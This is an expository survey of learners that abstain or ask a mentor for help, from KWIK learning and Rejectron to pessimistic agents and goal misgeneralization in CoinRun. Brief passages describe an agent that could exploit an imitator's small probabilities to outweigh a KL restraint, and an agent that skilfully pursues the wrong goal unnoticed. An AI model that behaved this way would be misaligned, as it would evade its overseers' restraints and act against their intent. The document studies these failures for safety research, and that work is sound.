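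KWIK learning also assumes that the target function lies in H. In the network, the cost of [0,1,1] is certain only if costs are weighted sums. If edges without the first feature carried a surcharge, the learner would still answer "2" and be wrong. An ensemble whose members all read the letter "I" as a 1 fails in much the same way, because agreement is informative only if at least one of the hypotheses is right.

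The definition makes this failure harder to notice because it limits "don't know" replies even when the target is outside H, although the answers then need not be accurate. In that case, a learner may use up its "don't know" replies and start answering wrongly. The enumeration algorithm can detect the problem if its observations rule out every hypothesis on its list, but this is not guaranteed to happen before it answers wrongly. Li, Littman and Walsh leave the case of a target outside H as an open problem.

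### Allowing a few mistakes

In 2010, Sayedi and colleagues proposed a relaxation in which the learner may make at most k mistakes and tries to minimise the number of "don't know" replies. Their version of the protocol reveals the correct label after every prediction, including confident ones.

Suppose H has 10,000 hypotheses and the learner may make one mistake. For each input, it counts how many of the remaining hypotheses predict each label. If the minority has fewer than 100 members, it answers with the majority. Otherwise it replies "I don't know". Each "I don't know" eliminates at least 100 hypotheses, so there can be at most 100 of them before the first mistake. If the learner makes a mistake, the target must be in the minority, so fewer than 100 hypotheses remain and the enumeration algorithm can finish with fewer than 100 further "I don't know" replies. The learner therefore gives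 fewer than 200 such replies in total, compared with 9,999 when no mistakes are allowed.

Adjusting the cutoff as the list shrinks improves the bound for one mistake to about √(2|H|), or 141 in this example. For k mistakes, the general bound is

(k + 1) |H|^(1/(k+1))

which gives about 65 replies for two mistakes and 40 for three. A learner that may make 14 mistakes never needs to decline, because it can always answer with the majority and each mistake at least halves the list. The calculation matches a well-known puzzle about finding the highest floor from which an egg can fall without breaking. With two eggs and 100 floors, 14 drops are enough.

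This general method has to count hypotheses, which takes too long when H is very large. Sayedi and colleagues also give fast algorithms for particular classes. One of them learns rules of the form "positive if at least one of these variables is present". For example, a diner may react to some unknown subset of n ingredients:

- If a meal contains a known trigger, the learner predicts a reaction.
- If every ingredient is known to be safe, it predicts none.
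- If there is no known trigger and exactly one undecided ingredient, it replies "I don't know".
- If there is no known trigger and there are two or more undecided ingredients, it predicts a reaction.

Each mistake shows that at least two ingredients are safe, and each "don't know" settles whether one is safe. If the learner makes M mistakes, it declines at most n − 2M times, and M is at most n/2. Mistakes and "don't know" answers together never exceed n, the worst-case number of mistakes for a learner that always answers. So whenever declining is less harmful than a mistake, this learner does less total harm in the worst case. All its mistakes are false alarms, since it predicts "no reaction" only when every ingredient is known to be safe.

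Whether the trade is acceptable depends on the worst mistake the learner could make. The bounds limit the number of mistakes regardless of their severity, so they do not help if a single mistake could be catastrophic.

### Inductive ambiguity

Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies risks from advanced AI, took up KWIK learning because it allows no wrong answers. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) sets out a research agenda that begins with *inductive ambiguity identification*, which aims to build a system that recognises when its training data do not determine the right answer and asks a person only then.

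They illustrate this with an old parable about an army that trained a network to tell Soviet tanks from American ones. All the photographs of Soviet tanks were taken on sunny days and all those of American tanks on cloudy days, so the network learned to recognise brightness. A rule based on brightness fitted the data as well as a rule based on the tanks themselves. A KWIK learner with both rules in its hypothesis class would output "I don't know" for a bright picture of an American tank, and a person's label would then eliminate the wrong rule.

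Taylor and colleagues also considered conformal prediction but judged it insufficient for their purpose, because a prediction set that contains the truth 95% of the time still allows errors, and in some settings even one error is unacceptable. Conformal prediction also relies on exchangeability, which fails when the environment reacts to the system. For instance, the Soviet army might disguise its tanks once it learns of the classifier.

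KWIK learning avoids both problems but has the limits described above. Efficient algorithms existed only for simple classes, such as small finite sets and linear functions of a few variables, and a neural network is far more complex than either. Taylor and colleagues also discuss a version by Szita and Szepesvári (2011) that tolerates some targets outside H, but even for linear functions, the number of labels it needs may grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. Taylor and colleagues conclude that the framework needs significant further work before it could be used for highly capable systems.

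MIRI's *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk* (2017), the text of a talk by Jessica Taylor, describes an attempt to weaken the assumption about the target. The system has a *prior* Q, a probability for each possible function from inputs to labels, and the designer accepts that Q is wrong. Some unknown prior P is the right one. The *grain of truth* assumption is that, for every function f,

Q(f) ≥ P(f) / k

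With k = 20, the system must give at least 2% probability to a function that should have 40%. The goal is to classify almost as well as a system that started with P. Taylor reported early results suggesting that this is possible without catastrophic behaviour in at least some cases. The assumption still fails if the system's prior, Q, gives the true function no probability.

### Learning from an unlabelled test batch

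A designer can drop the requirement to answer inputs one at a time. Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, give the learner n labelled training examples and a batch of n unlabelled test inputs, which may come from any distribution or even from an adversary. Their algorithm, Rejectron, works like this:

1. Train an ordinary classifier h on the labelled examples.
2. Search the hypothesis class for another classifier c that agrees with h on every training example but disagrees with it on more than a share ε of the test batch, counting only test inputs not yet rejected.
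3. Reject every input on which c and h disagree.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no such c exists, then answer the remaining inputs with h.

Each round rejects more than a share ε of the batch, so there are fewer than 1/ε rounds. When the algorithm stops, h is still wrong on at most a share ε of the batch. If h were wrong on more, the true function f would disagree with h on that larger share while agreeing with it on all the training examples, which h fits perfectly. Then f would have qualified as c, and the algorithm would not have stopped.

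In the tank example, if h has learned to classify by brightness and the test batch contains many bright pictures of American tanks, a classifier based on the type of tank agrees with h on the training set but disagrees on those pictures. Rejectron would then reject them, as long as the hypothesis class contains such a classifier.

Goldwasser and colleagues use intervals on a line to show why the learner needs the batch. Suppose the positive inputs form one unknown interval and all the training examples happen to be negative. The interval could lie in any gap between them, so a learner without the batch would have to reject inputs in every gap to avoid errors. With the batch, it can reject only the inputs in gaps that contain many test inputs. If it accepts at most k test inputs in any one gap, it makes at most k errors, because the interval fits inside a single gap. Intervals on a line are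 impossible to learn in the KWIK setting, where inputs arrive one by one.

A learner that sees the inputs together can also detect repetition. A spammer who finds one image that fools a filter can send it thousands of times, and if the image looks ordinary, no rule fixed in advance would catch it. Similarly, early lung scans of COVID-19 patients might have looked unremarkable individually but suspicious as a group. Clinics often need an answer before the batch is complete, and then the method can only flag cases in retrospect.

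### What Rejectron guarantees

The guarantee covers two quantities. One is the share of test inputs that the learner answers wrongly, and the other is the share of *familiar* inputs, those from the training distribution, that it rejects. With probability at least 1 − δ, they are at most 2ε* and ε* respectively, where

ε* = √(8d ln(2n) / n) + 8 ln(16/δ) / n

Here d is the *VC dimension* of the hypothesis class, a measure of how many different labellings its members can produce. It is 2 for intervals on a line. With δ = 0.05 and 10,000 examples in each set, ε* is about 0.13, so the error bound is 26%. With a million examples, the bounds fall to about 3% for errors and 1.5% for rejections. These worst-case bounds are weak for such a simple class, though a learner may do much better in practice.

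Like KnowNo's guarantee, this one limits wrong answers as a share of all inputs, so the error rate among the inputs the learner answers can be much higher. The share of test inputs it rejects has no fixed limit, nor should it, because some batches contain nothing familiar. The rejected share is at most the rejected share of familiar inputs plus the total variation distance between the two distributions.

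Goldwasser and colleagues prove that for some classes no algorithm can do substantially better. The sum of the two quantities cannot in general fall faster than √(d/n), whereas the error of ordinary learning without a shift falls roughly as d/n. Halving the bound therefore takes about four times as much data, rather than twice as much.

Rejectron also relies on the true function being in the class and staying the same between training and use. If the best available function is wrong on a share η of the inputs in both settings, no learner can guarantee a sum below the order of √η, which is on the order of 0.1 for η = 0.01. This loss is much milder than the exponential number of labels needed in the version of KWIK that allows targets outside the class.

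In small experiments with handwritten letters, Goldwasser and colleagues tested a variant that does not use the training labels. After training on lower-case letters, they added capitals to one test set and repeated misclassified examples in another. The variant was accurate on the letters it accepted, and most of those it rejected were capitals or repeated examples. The researchers also warn against using the method instead of collecting better data. For example, a face classifier trained mostly on light-skinned people might reject dark-skinned people far more often, and those rejections would themselves be harmful.

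### Rejecting the whole test set

The search in Rejectron's second step can take impractically long even for simple classes. *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan, 2023) makes the task easier by letting the learner reject the entire test set. If the learner accepts, its error on that set must be at most ε. If the test inputs have the same distribution as the training inputs, it must accept. Both conditions must hold with high probability.

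One algorithm compares averages in the test set with those expected from the training distribution. If the training inputs follow a standard bell curve in every dimension, each feature should average 0, its square 1, and the product of two different features 0. The algorithm checks all such averages up to a chosen degree and rejects the test set if any is too far off. Otherwise, it fits a polynomial to the training labels and uses the polynomial's sign to answer. This works for rules that suitable polynomials can bound closely from above and below, because matching averages ensure that those polynomials stay close together on the test set.

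Another algorithm applies to *halfspaces*, rules that separate positive from negative inputs with a flat boundary. If the boundary passes through the origin, the training data determine its direction up to a small error, which leaves a thin wedge of inputs whose labels are uncertain. The learner accepts the test set if few test inputs fall in the wedge. As with the enumeration algorithm, its decision depends only on inputs on which the plausible rules disagree, so it can accept a test set that looks very different from the training data.

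Some rules remain hard to learn when the data distribution shifts. One example is a *monotone* function of d yes-or-no variables, whose output never changes from "yes" to "no" when a variable is switched on. When training and test data come from the same distribution, known methods learn such functions in time exponential in roughly √d. Klivans and colleagues prove that any algorithm in their framework needs time exponential in d.

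Rejecting a whole test set is crude if only a few inputs are strange. A clinic that received 950 ordinary photographs and 50 odd ones would get either 1,000 answers or none. *Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Patel and colleagues, 2026) proves that a learner that accepts or rejects whole test sets can be used to build one that rejects individual inputs, as Rejectron does. When the original learner rejects a test set, it has found some difference between the test inputs and the training inputs. The construction uses these differences to divide the input space into regions and runs the learner again within them. It ends with three kinds of region: those where the learner accepts, those that contain almost only training inputs, and those that contain almost only test inputs. The new learner rejects inputs in the last kind.

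The equivalence holds when the training distribution can be anything. Rejecting individual inputs was already known to be computationally hard for halfspaces in that setting, so rejecting whole test sets must be hard too. Efficient algorithms therefore need some assumption about the training data or some additional source of information.

In *Iterative Chow Filtering for Learning with Distribution Shift*, Chandrasekaran, Gkrinias and colleagues (2026) assume that the training distribution is known. Their algorithm learns a classifier and separates the inputs it labels positive from those it labels negative. Within each group, it looks for a polynomial whose average is much larger over the test inputs than over the training inputs. It rejects the region where that polynomial is large, then repeats the search. Each step rejects a much larger share of the test inputs than of the training inputs,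 so few familiar inputs are rejected.

This gave much faster learning for several classes. For rules that combine s conjunctions with "or", when all settings of the d variables are equally common in training, the running time fell from about d^√s to about d^(log² s), ignoring constants and smaller factors in the exponents. The algorithm makes no assumption about where the test inputs come from, but few real collections of photographs or text have a training distribution as simple as the ones in these theorems.

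Klivans, Patel and colleagues instead give the learner more information. Before it sees any test inputs, their learner can query the labels of inputs it chooses. It uses these labels to locate the boundary of a halfspace precisely, and later accepts only inputs that lie clearly on one side. The queries make halfspaces efficiently learnable with no assumption about either distribution. They all come before deployment, so the person who answers them need not be available when a strange input arrives.

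## Agents that ask a mentor when mistakes cannot be undone

A learner that replies "I don't know" still needs to find the answer. Most reinforcement learning agents find it by trying an action and observing the result, which is unacceptable if the action could cause a fatal crash. An agent can instead ask a *mentor*, a person or trusted policy that shows it what to do, though it should ask sparingly. Theorists have studied whether such an agent can learn without causing a disaster or needing the mentor forever.

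### How small risks add up

Suppose an agent has a 0.1% chance of causing an irreparable error at each step. Its average loss per step is only 0.001, but its chance of surviving 1,000 steps is

0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

and its chance of surviving 10,000 steps is about 1 in 22,000. To have a 99% chance of surviving 1,000 steps, it would need to cut the risk to about 0.001% per step.

Learning theorists usually measure an agent by its *regret*, the reward it loses compared with a reference policy. A typical guarantee is that regret is *sublinear*, meaning that total regret over T steps grows more slowly than T, so the average per step approaches zero as T increases. An agent with a 1/√T risk of a fatal mistake at each step would meet this standard, but its chance of surviving the whole run falls as T increases, even though its risk per step falls. In a run of 100 steps, the risk per step is 10% and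 the chance of survival is about 1 in 38,000. In a run of 10,000 steps, the risk per step is 1% and the chance of survival is about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁴.

Most of the theory avoids this problem by assuming that the agent can recover from any error, either because the environment resets or because every state is reachable from every other. Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, gives a small example of why some such assumption is necessary. In one environment, action *a* earns a reward of 1 at every step, while action *b* leads to a *trap*, a state where the reward is 0 forever. In a second environment, the two actions are swapped. Before acting, an agent has no evidence about which environment it is in, so any rule it follows does badly in at least one.

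An agent that keeps exploring has even worse prospects. An *asymptotically optimal* agent is one whose expected future reward approaches the best achievable from its current position, in any computable environment. It has to keep testing actions that look bad, because one of them might turn out to be better. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, prove that such an agent will, with probability 1, either destroy itself or lose all ability to do so. They call the second outcome incapacitation, because an advanced agent in the real world that could not even destroy itself would have lost much of its capacity to act. The proof assumes that no course of action gives near-maximal reward forever. An agent in a trap still counts as optimal if no other policy would do better from there, so being asymptotically optimal does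 not protect an agent from traps.

### Planning for the worst plausible world

In the same year, Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, described an idealised agent that avoids new kinds of disaster without a list of what to avoid. The agent starts with a large set of *world-models*, each of which predicts the observations and rewards that follow from any sequence of actions. It gives each model a weight, the probability that the model is true, and updates the weights by Bayes' rule. At each step it plans as follows:

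1. Take the world-models in order of weight until their total weight exceeds a fixed level β, such as 0.95.
2. Value each plan by its expected reward in the worst of these models.
3. Choose the plan with the highest value.

Suppose a delivery robot can cross a frozen lake or take the road, and it has three world-models. The table gives the value of each plan on a scale from 0 to 1.

| World-model | Weight | Cross the ice | Take the road |
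|---|---|---|---|
| Ice thick, road open | 0.90 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Ice thin, road open | 0.08 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Ice thick, road washed away | 0.02 | 0.9 | 0 |

An agent that maximised its average reward would cross the ice, because crossing has an expected value of 0.83 and the road has 0.59. With β = 0.85, the pessimistic agent considers only the first model and also crosses. With β = 0.95, it considers the first two models. The worst value of crossing is then 0 and the worst value of the road is 0.6, so it takes the road. With β = 0.99, it considers all three models, and both plans have a worst value of 0.

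In that last case the agent defers to the mentor, who chooses the action. It may also defer when it has an acceptable plan of its own. It draws one world-model and one model of the mentor's policy at random, according to their weights, and calculates the value of letting that mentor act in that world. It defers if this value exceeds that of its own plan by more than a random positive margin, so it asks most often when the mentor might do much better. For example, the β = 0.95 robot might draw the first world and a mentor who crosses the ice. Letting the mentor act then has a value of 0.9, compared with 0.6 for the robot's plan. If the margin is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 2, the robot has a 15% chance of deferring.

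### Respecting precedent

Cohen and Hutter prove three results about this agent, assuming that its models include the true world and the mentor's true policy. With probability 1, its policy is at least as valuable as the mentor's in the long run. The probability that it defers to the mentor approaches zero. For any event in a broad class, if the event has never happened before, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never be the one to cause it.

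The proof uses a world-model that the designer never has to write down. Let E be some disaster, and let μ be the true world. If the agent's set of models is rich enough, it also contains a model μ_E that matches μ exactly until E happens and then predicts zero reward forever. Until E happens, every observation fits the two models equally well, so the ratio of their weights never changes. If β is close enough to 1, μ_E always stays among the models that the agent considers. Any plan that causes E then has a worst value of zero, so the agent either finds another plan or defers. The probability that the agent never causes E for the first time is at least

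1 − (1 − β) / (c_E w(μ))

Here w(μ) is the agent's initial weight on the true world, and c_E is its initial weight on μ_E divided by w(μ).

The designer can leave E undefined but must set a limit on the computation needed to check whether E has happened. But the required level of pessimism can be extreme. Suppose the true world starts with a weight of 0.01 and μ_E with a thousandth of that. Then β must be at least 0.9999999 to bring the bound on the probability of causing E down to 1%. Cohen and Hutter note that a long initial period of actions by the mentor would raise the weight of the true world, so less pessimism would be needed. More complicated disasters would tend to have a smaller c_E and so require more pessimism.

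The theorem allows for the mentor causing E. Once the mentor has done so, E has a precedent and the theorem no longer applies to it. The designer therefore has to trust the mentor not to cause a disaster. Cohen and Hutter argue that this is easier than trusting a supervisor to interrupt the agent in time, because a person may fail to recognise a complicated sequence of actions that leads to disaster, yet be very unlikely to carry it out.

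The agent can do more than imitate its mentor. In one example, the mentor tosses a fair coin at each step to choose between "heads", which earns 1, and "tails", which earns 1/2. Whatever the value of β, the agent chooses heads more than half the time in the long run, so it does better than the mentor. Cohen and Hutter do not prove how large such gains would be in complex environments.

They also give no practical algorithm for a powerful version of the agent, because updating weights over a very large set of world-models takes too much computation. In a later post, *Safety cases for Pessimism*, Cohen suggests an approximation. A designer would train an adversary, a single world-model that must fit past observations almost as well as the best model does while predicting the lowest rewards it can. The agent would then practise in the world this model simulates. If the adversary can produce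 a plausible disaster for every action, the agent cannot act. Cohen therefore suggests limiting the pessimism to particular questions, such as whether a statement is a lie.

*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) applies the same idea to a common way of restraining trained agents. The designer rewards an agent for success but penalises it for departing from a trusted policy, as measured by *KL divergence*. In practice, the designer often has only an imitator trained to predict the trusted policy. Suppose a person would never take some new action, but the imitator, which had no such case in its training data, gives it a probability of 1 in 1,000. An agent that always took this action would have a KL penalty of only ln 1,000 ≈ 6.9, which a large enough reward could outweigh. A pessimistic imitator, with high probability, never gives an action more probability than the trusted policy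 would, so it would give this one zero, making the penalty infinite. Its probabilities can add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the chance that it makes no choice and a person has to help. The agent therefore avoids any action the person might never take, not only those the person is known never to take.

### Delegating actions that might be unsafe

Kosoy's agent has a more restricted task, with a finite number of states and actions, but a stronger guarantee. It can act itself or let an advisor choose the action and observe what the advisor does. The advisor must never take an action that leads into a trap, and must have at least a small probability of taking an optimal action in every state.

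The agent has a finite list of hypotheses, each describing both the environment and the advisor. It draws one at random, weighted by probability, and follows the best policy for it for a while before drawing again. Before each action, it checks whether any other hypothesis that is still plausible implies that the advisor would never take that action in the current state. If one does, the agent delegates to the advisor. This resembles the enumeration algorithm in KWIK learning, except that the hypotheses have to agree only that the action is safe, not on how good it is.

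Kosoy measures task length by the agent's planning horizon H, roughly the number of future steps that matter to it. Regret grows at most in proportion to H^(3/4), and the number of delegations scales as H^(1/4). For a horizon of 10,000 steps, these powers are 1,000 and 10. Cohen and Hutter's results hold only in the limit and give no such rates. Kosoy's agent also approaches the best possible performance even if the advisor performs poorly, because the advisor sometimes demonstrates an optimal action.

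However, the worst-case regret bound also grows in proportion to N^(3/2), where N is the number of hypotheses. With 100 hypotheses this is a factor of 1,000, and if the other constants are ignored, the bound guarantees nothing until the horizon exceeds about 10¹² steps. A real-world agent may also never meet exactly the same state twice, so it needs a way to apply advice about one situation to another.

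### Measuring the chance of survival

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, drop Bayesian inference and use similarity between inputs instead. At each step t, the agent observes an input xₜ and either chooses an action yₜ or asks the mentor. The payoff μₜ(xₜ, yₜ) is the probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step, given that none has happened before. The probability of avoiding it for the whole run is the product of the payoffs. If π(x) is the mentor's action for input x, the agent's regret is

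R = ∏ₜ μₜ(xₜ, π(xₜ)) − ∏ₜ μₜ(xₜ, yₜ)

If the mentor would complete the run safely with probability 0.99 and the agent with probability 0.95, the regret is 0.04.

The goal is *subconstant* regret, which means that total regret, not just the average per step, approaches zero as the run length T increases. The designer sets the agent's level of caution according to T, so an agent built for a longer run takes smaller risks from the start. The agent does not necessarily become safer as a single run goes on. The number of questions must be sublinear in T, so the agent asks on a smaller share of steps as T increases.

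The agent never observes the payoffs, because in practice people observe only whether a catastrophe has happened and not how likely it was. It learns only from the mentor's actions, so it needs an assumption that connects one input to another. Plaut and colleagues call theirs *local generalization*. For any inputs x and x′ and some constant L,

|μₜ(x, π(x)) − μₜ(x, π(x′))| ≤ L‖x − x′‖

The left side is the change in safety when the agent faces x but does what the mentor would have done for x′. The right side is proportional to the distance between the two inputs. If L = 0.1 and the inputs are 0.02 apart, taking the mentor's action for x′ adds at most 0.002 to the risk.

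### Why some agents must keep asking

Local generalization alone is not enough to keep an agent safe. Plaut and colleagues prove that an agent that asks the mentor on a vanishing share of steps will almost certainly cause a catastrophe in some environments, even though the mentor is perfectly safe there.

The proof uses two actions and inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1. It divides this range into f equal sections. In each section, one action is safe throughout. The payoff of the other is 1 at both ends of the section and falls to 1 − L/(2f) in the middle, the steepest drop that local generalization allows. Both actions are safe at the ends, so knowing which action is safe throughout one section gives no information about which is safe throughout the next.

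Suppose L = 1 and the agent asks 1,000 questions in a million steps. With 10,000 sections, it has advice about at most a tenth of them. On the remaining 900,000 or so steps it can only guess, and it guesses wrong about 450,000 times. Each wrong guess carries an average risk of just 0.000025, but the agent's chance of surviving them all is about

e^(−450,000 × 0.000025) = e^(−11.25)

or 1 in 77,000.

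The number of sections must be well above the number of questions and well below the number of steps, T. With a million sections, a wrong guess would carry so little risk that even an agent that never asked would survive with probability about 0.88. If the number of questions grows more slowly than T, a suitable number of sections always exists for a long enough run, and the agent's regret approaches 1, the worst possible value.

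### Asking when no similar advice exists

The construction works because the mentor's policy can change arbitrarily many times. Plaut and colleagues get a positive result by assuming that the policy belongs to a known class of limited complexity. If the inputs can be arbitrary, the class must have a finite *Littlestone dimension*, which is the largest number of mistakes that an adversary can force on the best possible learner. This rules out some very simple classes, such as policies that brake whenever a number between 0 and 1 is above an unknown threshold. An adversary can keep choosing an input in the middle of the range where the threshold could still be and making the learner's prediction wrong, which forces mistakes without limit.

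If the inputs are *smooth*, the class needs only a finite VC dimension, which the threshold rule has. Smooth means no region of inputs is more than a fixed number of times as likely as it would be under a uniform distribution. An adversary can still influence the inputs but cannot choose them exactly.

The algorithm keeps a list of candidate policies with weights and repeats these steps:

1. Draw a policy at random, according to the weights, and find the action it proposes.
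2. With a small fixed probability, ask the mentor anyway, and reduce the weight of every policy that would have acted differently.
3. Among the recorded inputs for which the mentor chose the proposed action, find the one nearest to the current input. If it is more than a distance r away, ask the mentor, follow the advice and record it.
4. Otherwise, take the proposed action.

The third step differs from ordinary novelty detection because the recorded advice has to support the particular action. If the mentor has only ever braked in similar situations, no recorded advice supports accelerating there, so an agent that proposes to accelerate asks the mentor even though the situation is familiar.

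The first two steps are a version of a standard algorithm called Hedge, which limits how often the agent departs from the mentor's policy. The distance check limits the harm from each departure, since by local generalization each mistake adds at most L × r to the risk. In a run of a million steps with one-dimensional inputs, the settings in the theorem give r = 0.0001 and a 10% chance of a random question at each step. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the agent makes about 100 mistakes, each adding at most 0.0001 × L to the risk, for a total of at most about 0.01 × L.

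Under either set of conditions, both the regret and the share of steps on which the agent asks a question approach zero as T grows. The speed depends heavily on n, the number of input dimensions. Ignoring constants and logarithmic factors, the regret shrinks as T^(−1/(2n+1)) and the share of questions as T^(−1/(4n+2)). The table gives the values of these expressions for a million steps to show the effect of dimension, and they are not predictions for any actual system.

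| Dimensions (n) | Regret | Share of steps with a question |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 10% |
| 2 | 0.06 | 25% |
| 10 | 0.52 | 72% |
| 100 | 0.93 | 97% |

The agent needs recorded advice near every input it might meet, and the number of points this takes grows exponentially with the number of input dimensions, n. At a spacing of 0.1, a line of length 1 takes about ten points, but a ten-dimensional cube with sides of length 1 takes about ten billion. Images have thousands of dimensions, so the result would be useful in practice for them only if a few features captured everything relevant to safety.

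### When actions change what comes next

The theorem for that first model compares the agent and the mentor on the same sequence of inputs, so it cannot cover cases where the agent avoids catastrophe but ends up in a much worse situation than the mentor would have reached. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the approach to Markov decision processes in which some changes are permanent, the number of states can be infinite and the agent is never reset.

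Their measure of regret compares two separate runs from the same starting point, one by the mentor and one by the agent. Suppose one action leads to "Heaven", where the reward is 1 at every later step, and the other to "Hell", where it is always 0. If the mentor goes to Heaven and the agent goes to Hell, the agent's regret over T steps is T − 1. The agent would have almost no regret under the measures that count only performance from its current position.

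The proof splits this regret into the reward the agent loses by being in worse states than the mentor would have reached and the reward it loses by acting worse than the mentor would in those same states. Local generalization now applies to the probabilities of the next state, so an action supported by nearby advice leads to almost the same future as the mentor's action. If the agent's departures from the mentor add up to a 2% chance of ending up in a different state, it loses at most about 2% of the total reward from being in worse states. In general, the regret is at most T + 1 times the bound on the total added risk of catastrophe. Because that total risk approaches zero, the regret is sublinear.

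The number of questions the agent asks its mentor also grows sublinearly in T. Plaut and colleagues believe this is the first such guarantee for environments with irreversible changes and infinitely many states. Both the regret and the number of questions grow roughly as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), which is again close to T when n is large. The agent comes close to matching its mentor, but unlike Kosoy's agent, it is not guaranteed to do better than a mediocre mentor.

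### Does distance track danger?

Plaut and colleagues illustrate local generalization with X-rays. A spot 3 mm wide and one 3.1 mm wide usually carry a similar risk of cancer. If the risk jumped at 3 mm, a measure of similarity based on width would rate the two spots as similar even though they needed different treatment. A better measure would rate them as very different, but someone would have to know about the jump to build it.

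The algorithm does not need the value of L or a full description of the features, but it does need an accurate distance to the nearest relevant advice. If two inputs are 0.5 apart but the agent measures 0.0001, it will act without asking, and the added risk could be 5,000 times as large as the designer intended. The 2025 paper compares this requirement to needing a perfect OOD detector, which does not exist. For example, an agent using the earlier classifier, whose features for dogs and cats almost entirely overlapped, would treat advice about cats as advice about dogs.

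Without the assumption, every departure from the mentor's action could be fatal, so the agent would have to make no mistakes. Plaut and colleagues prove that this is impossible even with smooth inputs and a policy class of finite VC dimension.

### Who the mentor is

The theorems also assume that the designer knows a class of policies that contains the mentor's. A human mentor may rely on a sound or a memory that the agent cannot observe, or may give different advice about the same case on different days. No policy based only on the agent's inputs would then match the mentor's choices. Even with a suitable class, the computation can be enormous. The 2024 algorithm approximates the class with a list of up to (41/ε)^d policies, where d is the VC dimension and ε is the allowed error. For d = 10 and ε = 0.01, the list could contain about 10³⁶ policies.

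The mentor also has to be competent, because regret measures only the difference between the agent and the mentor. A mentor with a 0.1% risk per step would survive 1,000 steps 37% of the time, and an agent with zero regret could do just as badly. Plaut and colleagues suggest that it may be better not to build a system for applications where no mentor is almost perfectly safe.

Finally, the mentor has to answer every question before the agent acts. The theorems limit the total number of questions but allow many to arrive at once, and most are likely to come early, when the agent has little advice to use. Real supervisors have limited time, especially if one person oversees many systems.

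Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, consider an agent with no mentor. At each step, it can either follow a policy that works well on familiar inputs or abstain. Abstaining earns 0. Following the policy earns at most 1 but can lose any amount, although the reward cannot change faster than a known rate as inputs become less familiar. If extremely unfamiliar inputs are common enough, an agent that always tries its policy on the first step can have infinite expected regret. If all inputs are very unfamiliar, no algorithm can guarantee sublinear regret, because the agent cannot safely find out whether its policy works there.

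The algorithm abstains on any input farther than ln T from the most familiar one, where T is the number of steps. For a million steps, this distance is about 14. Within that distance, the algorithm divides the inputs into small cubes and follows its policy in each cube until the results show that the policy does harm there. The agent therefore learns only from mistakes that are small compared with the length of the run. If inputs are drawn independently from any fixed distribution, the algorithm's regret grows more slowly than T.

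In this model, a long enough run can make up for any single loss, so the model does not cover permanent traps. It also requires an action that is always safe. A surgical robot halfway through an operation may have no such action, because if it stopped, someone would still need to take over.

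## A game-playing agent that asks too late

Researchers have used video games to test agents that ask for help, since mistakes there are harmless and a second program can act as the mentor. In one of these games, CoinRun, a character starts at the left of a level and must get past obstacles and monsters to reach a coin. The coin is worth 10 points, and nothing else gives points. A program generates a new layout for each level, so an agent cannot succeed by memorising a route.

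Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall, then tested them with the coin in random places. The agents still got past the obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran on to the end of the level. In training, running right had always led to the coin, so agents earned the same reward whether they learned to seek the coin or just to run right.

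Langosco and colleagues call this *goal misgeneralization*. The agent stays capable in the new situation but acts as if it had a different goal from the one its designers rewarded. An observer can see at once when an agent's skills fail to carry over, because it gets stuck or hits a monster. The CoinRun agent plays as skilfully as it did in training, so an observer can tell that something is wrong only from the missing reward.

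The agent's reward predictions gave no warning either. Its training method produces an *actor*, which chooses the moves, and a *critic*, which predicts future reward. The critic's predictions were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to them. When the researchers made the end wall permeable, the agent ran through it all 114 times it got there, although the critic's prediction typically peaked just before the wall. The actor had apparently learned to go right and the critic to predict high reward near the wall, so neither had learned the intended goal.

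### A weak agent and an expert

In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tested whether asking for help could correct this error. They trained a "weak" agent with the coin at the far right and an expert agent with the coin in random places. The weak agent then played 1,000 levels with moved coins. At each step it either chose its own move or asked the expert to choose that move. Asking did not reduce the reward. The researchers compared methods of deciding when to ask by the average reward each earned when the agent asked for help on a given share of steps.

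The agent asked when its confidence was low. Its network gives a probability to every possible move. Trinh and colleagues recorded the highest of these at each step in the training levels and used percentiles of the recorded values as thresholds. With the 20th percentile, for example, the agent asks whenever its highest probability is lower than it was in 80% of training steps. Four other triggers used the highest logit, the probability of the move the agent had sampled, the logit of that move, and the entropy of the probabilities, which is high when they are spread over many moves.

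The agent earned more reward with each of the five triggers than it did playing without help, even when it asked very rarely, and the triggers did not differ significantly from one another. But an agent that asked with a fixed probability at every step, regardless of what was on the screen, did significantly better than an agent using any of the triggers.

### Doubt about the next move

In the recordings, the agent asked most often at the far-right wall, after it had passed the coin. It rarely asked at the coin itself.

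The triggers measure uncertainty about the next move, and the agent had little. Suppose its network gives a probability of 0.95 to moving right as the agent approaches a coin in the middle of a level. This confidence is reasonable for an agent that has learned to run right. It would fall if two moves seemed about equally good, as they might before a difficult jump. But none of the probabilities measures uncertainty about whether running right is still the correct goal.

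The request rates support this explanation. Each percentile threshold led to requests on very nearly the matching share of steps, so the agent was about as confident on the new levels as on the old ones. If the moved coins had made it less confident overall, the 20th-percentile threshold would have led to requests on more than 20% of steps.

Trinh and colleagues suggest that the agent asks at the wall because it detects that the coin is missing. A simpler possibility is that the agent was unsure how to move there, whether or not it could recognise a coin. In training, it touched the coin when it reached the wall, which ended the level, so it had never been at the wall with the game still running.

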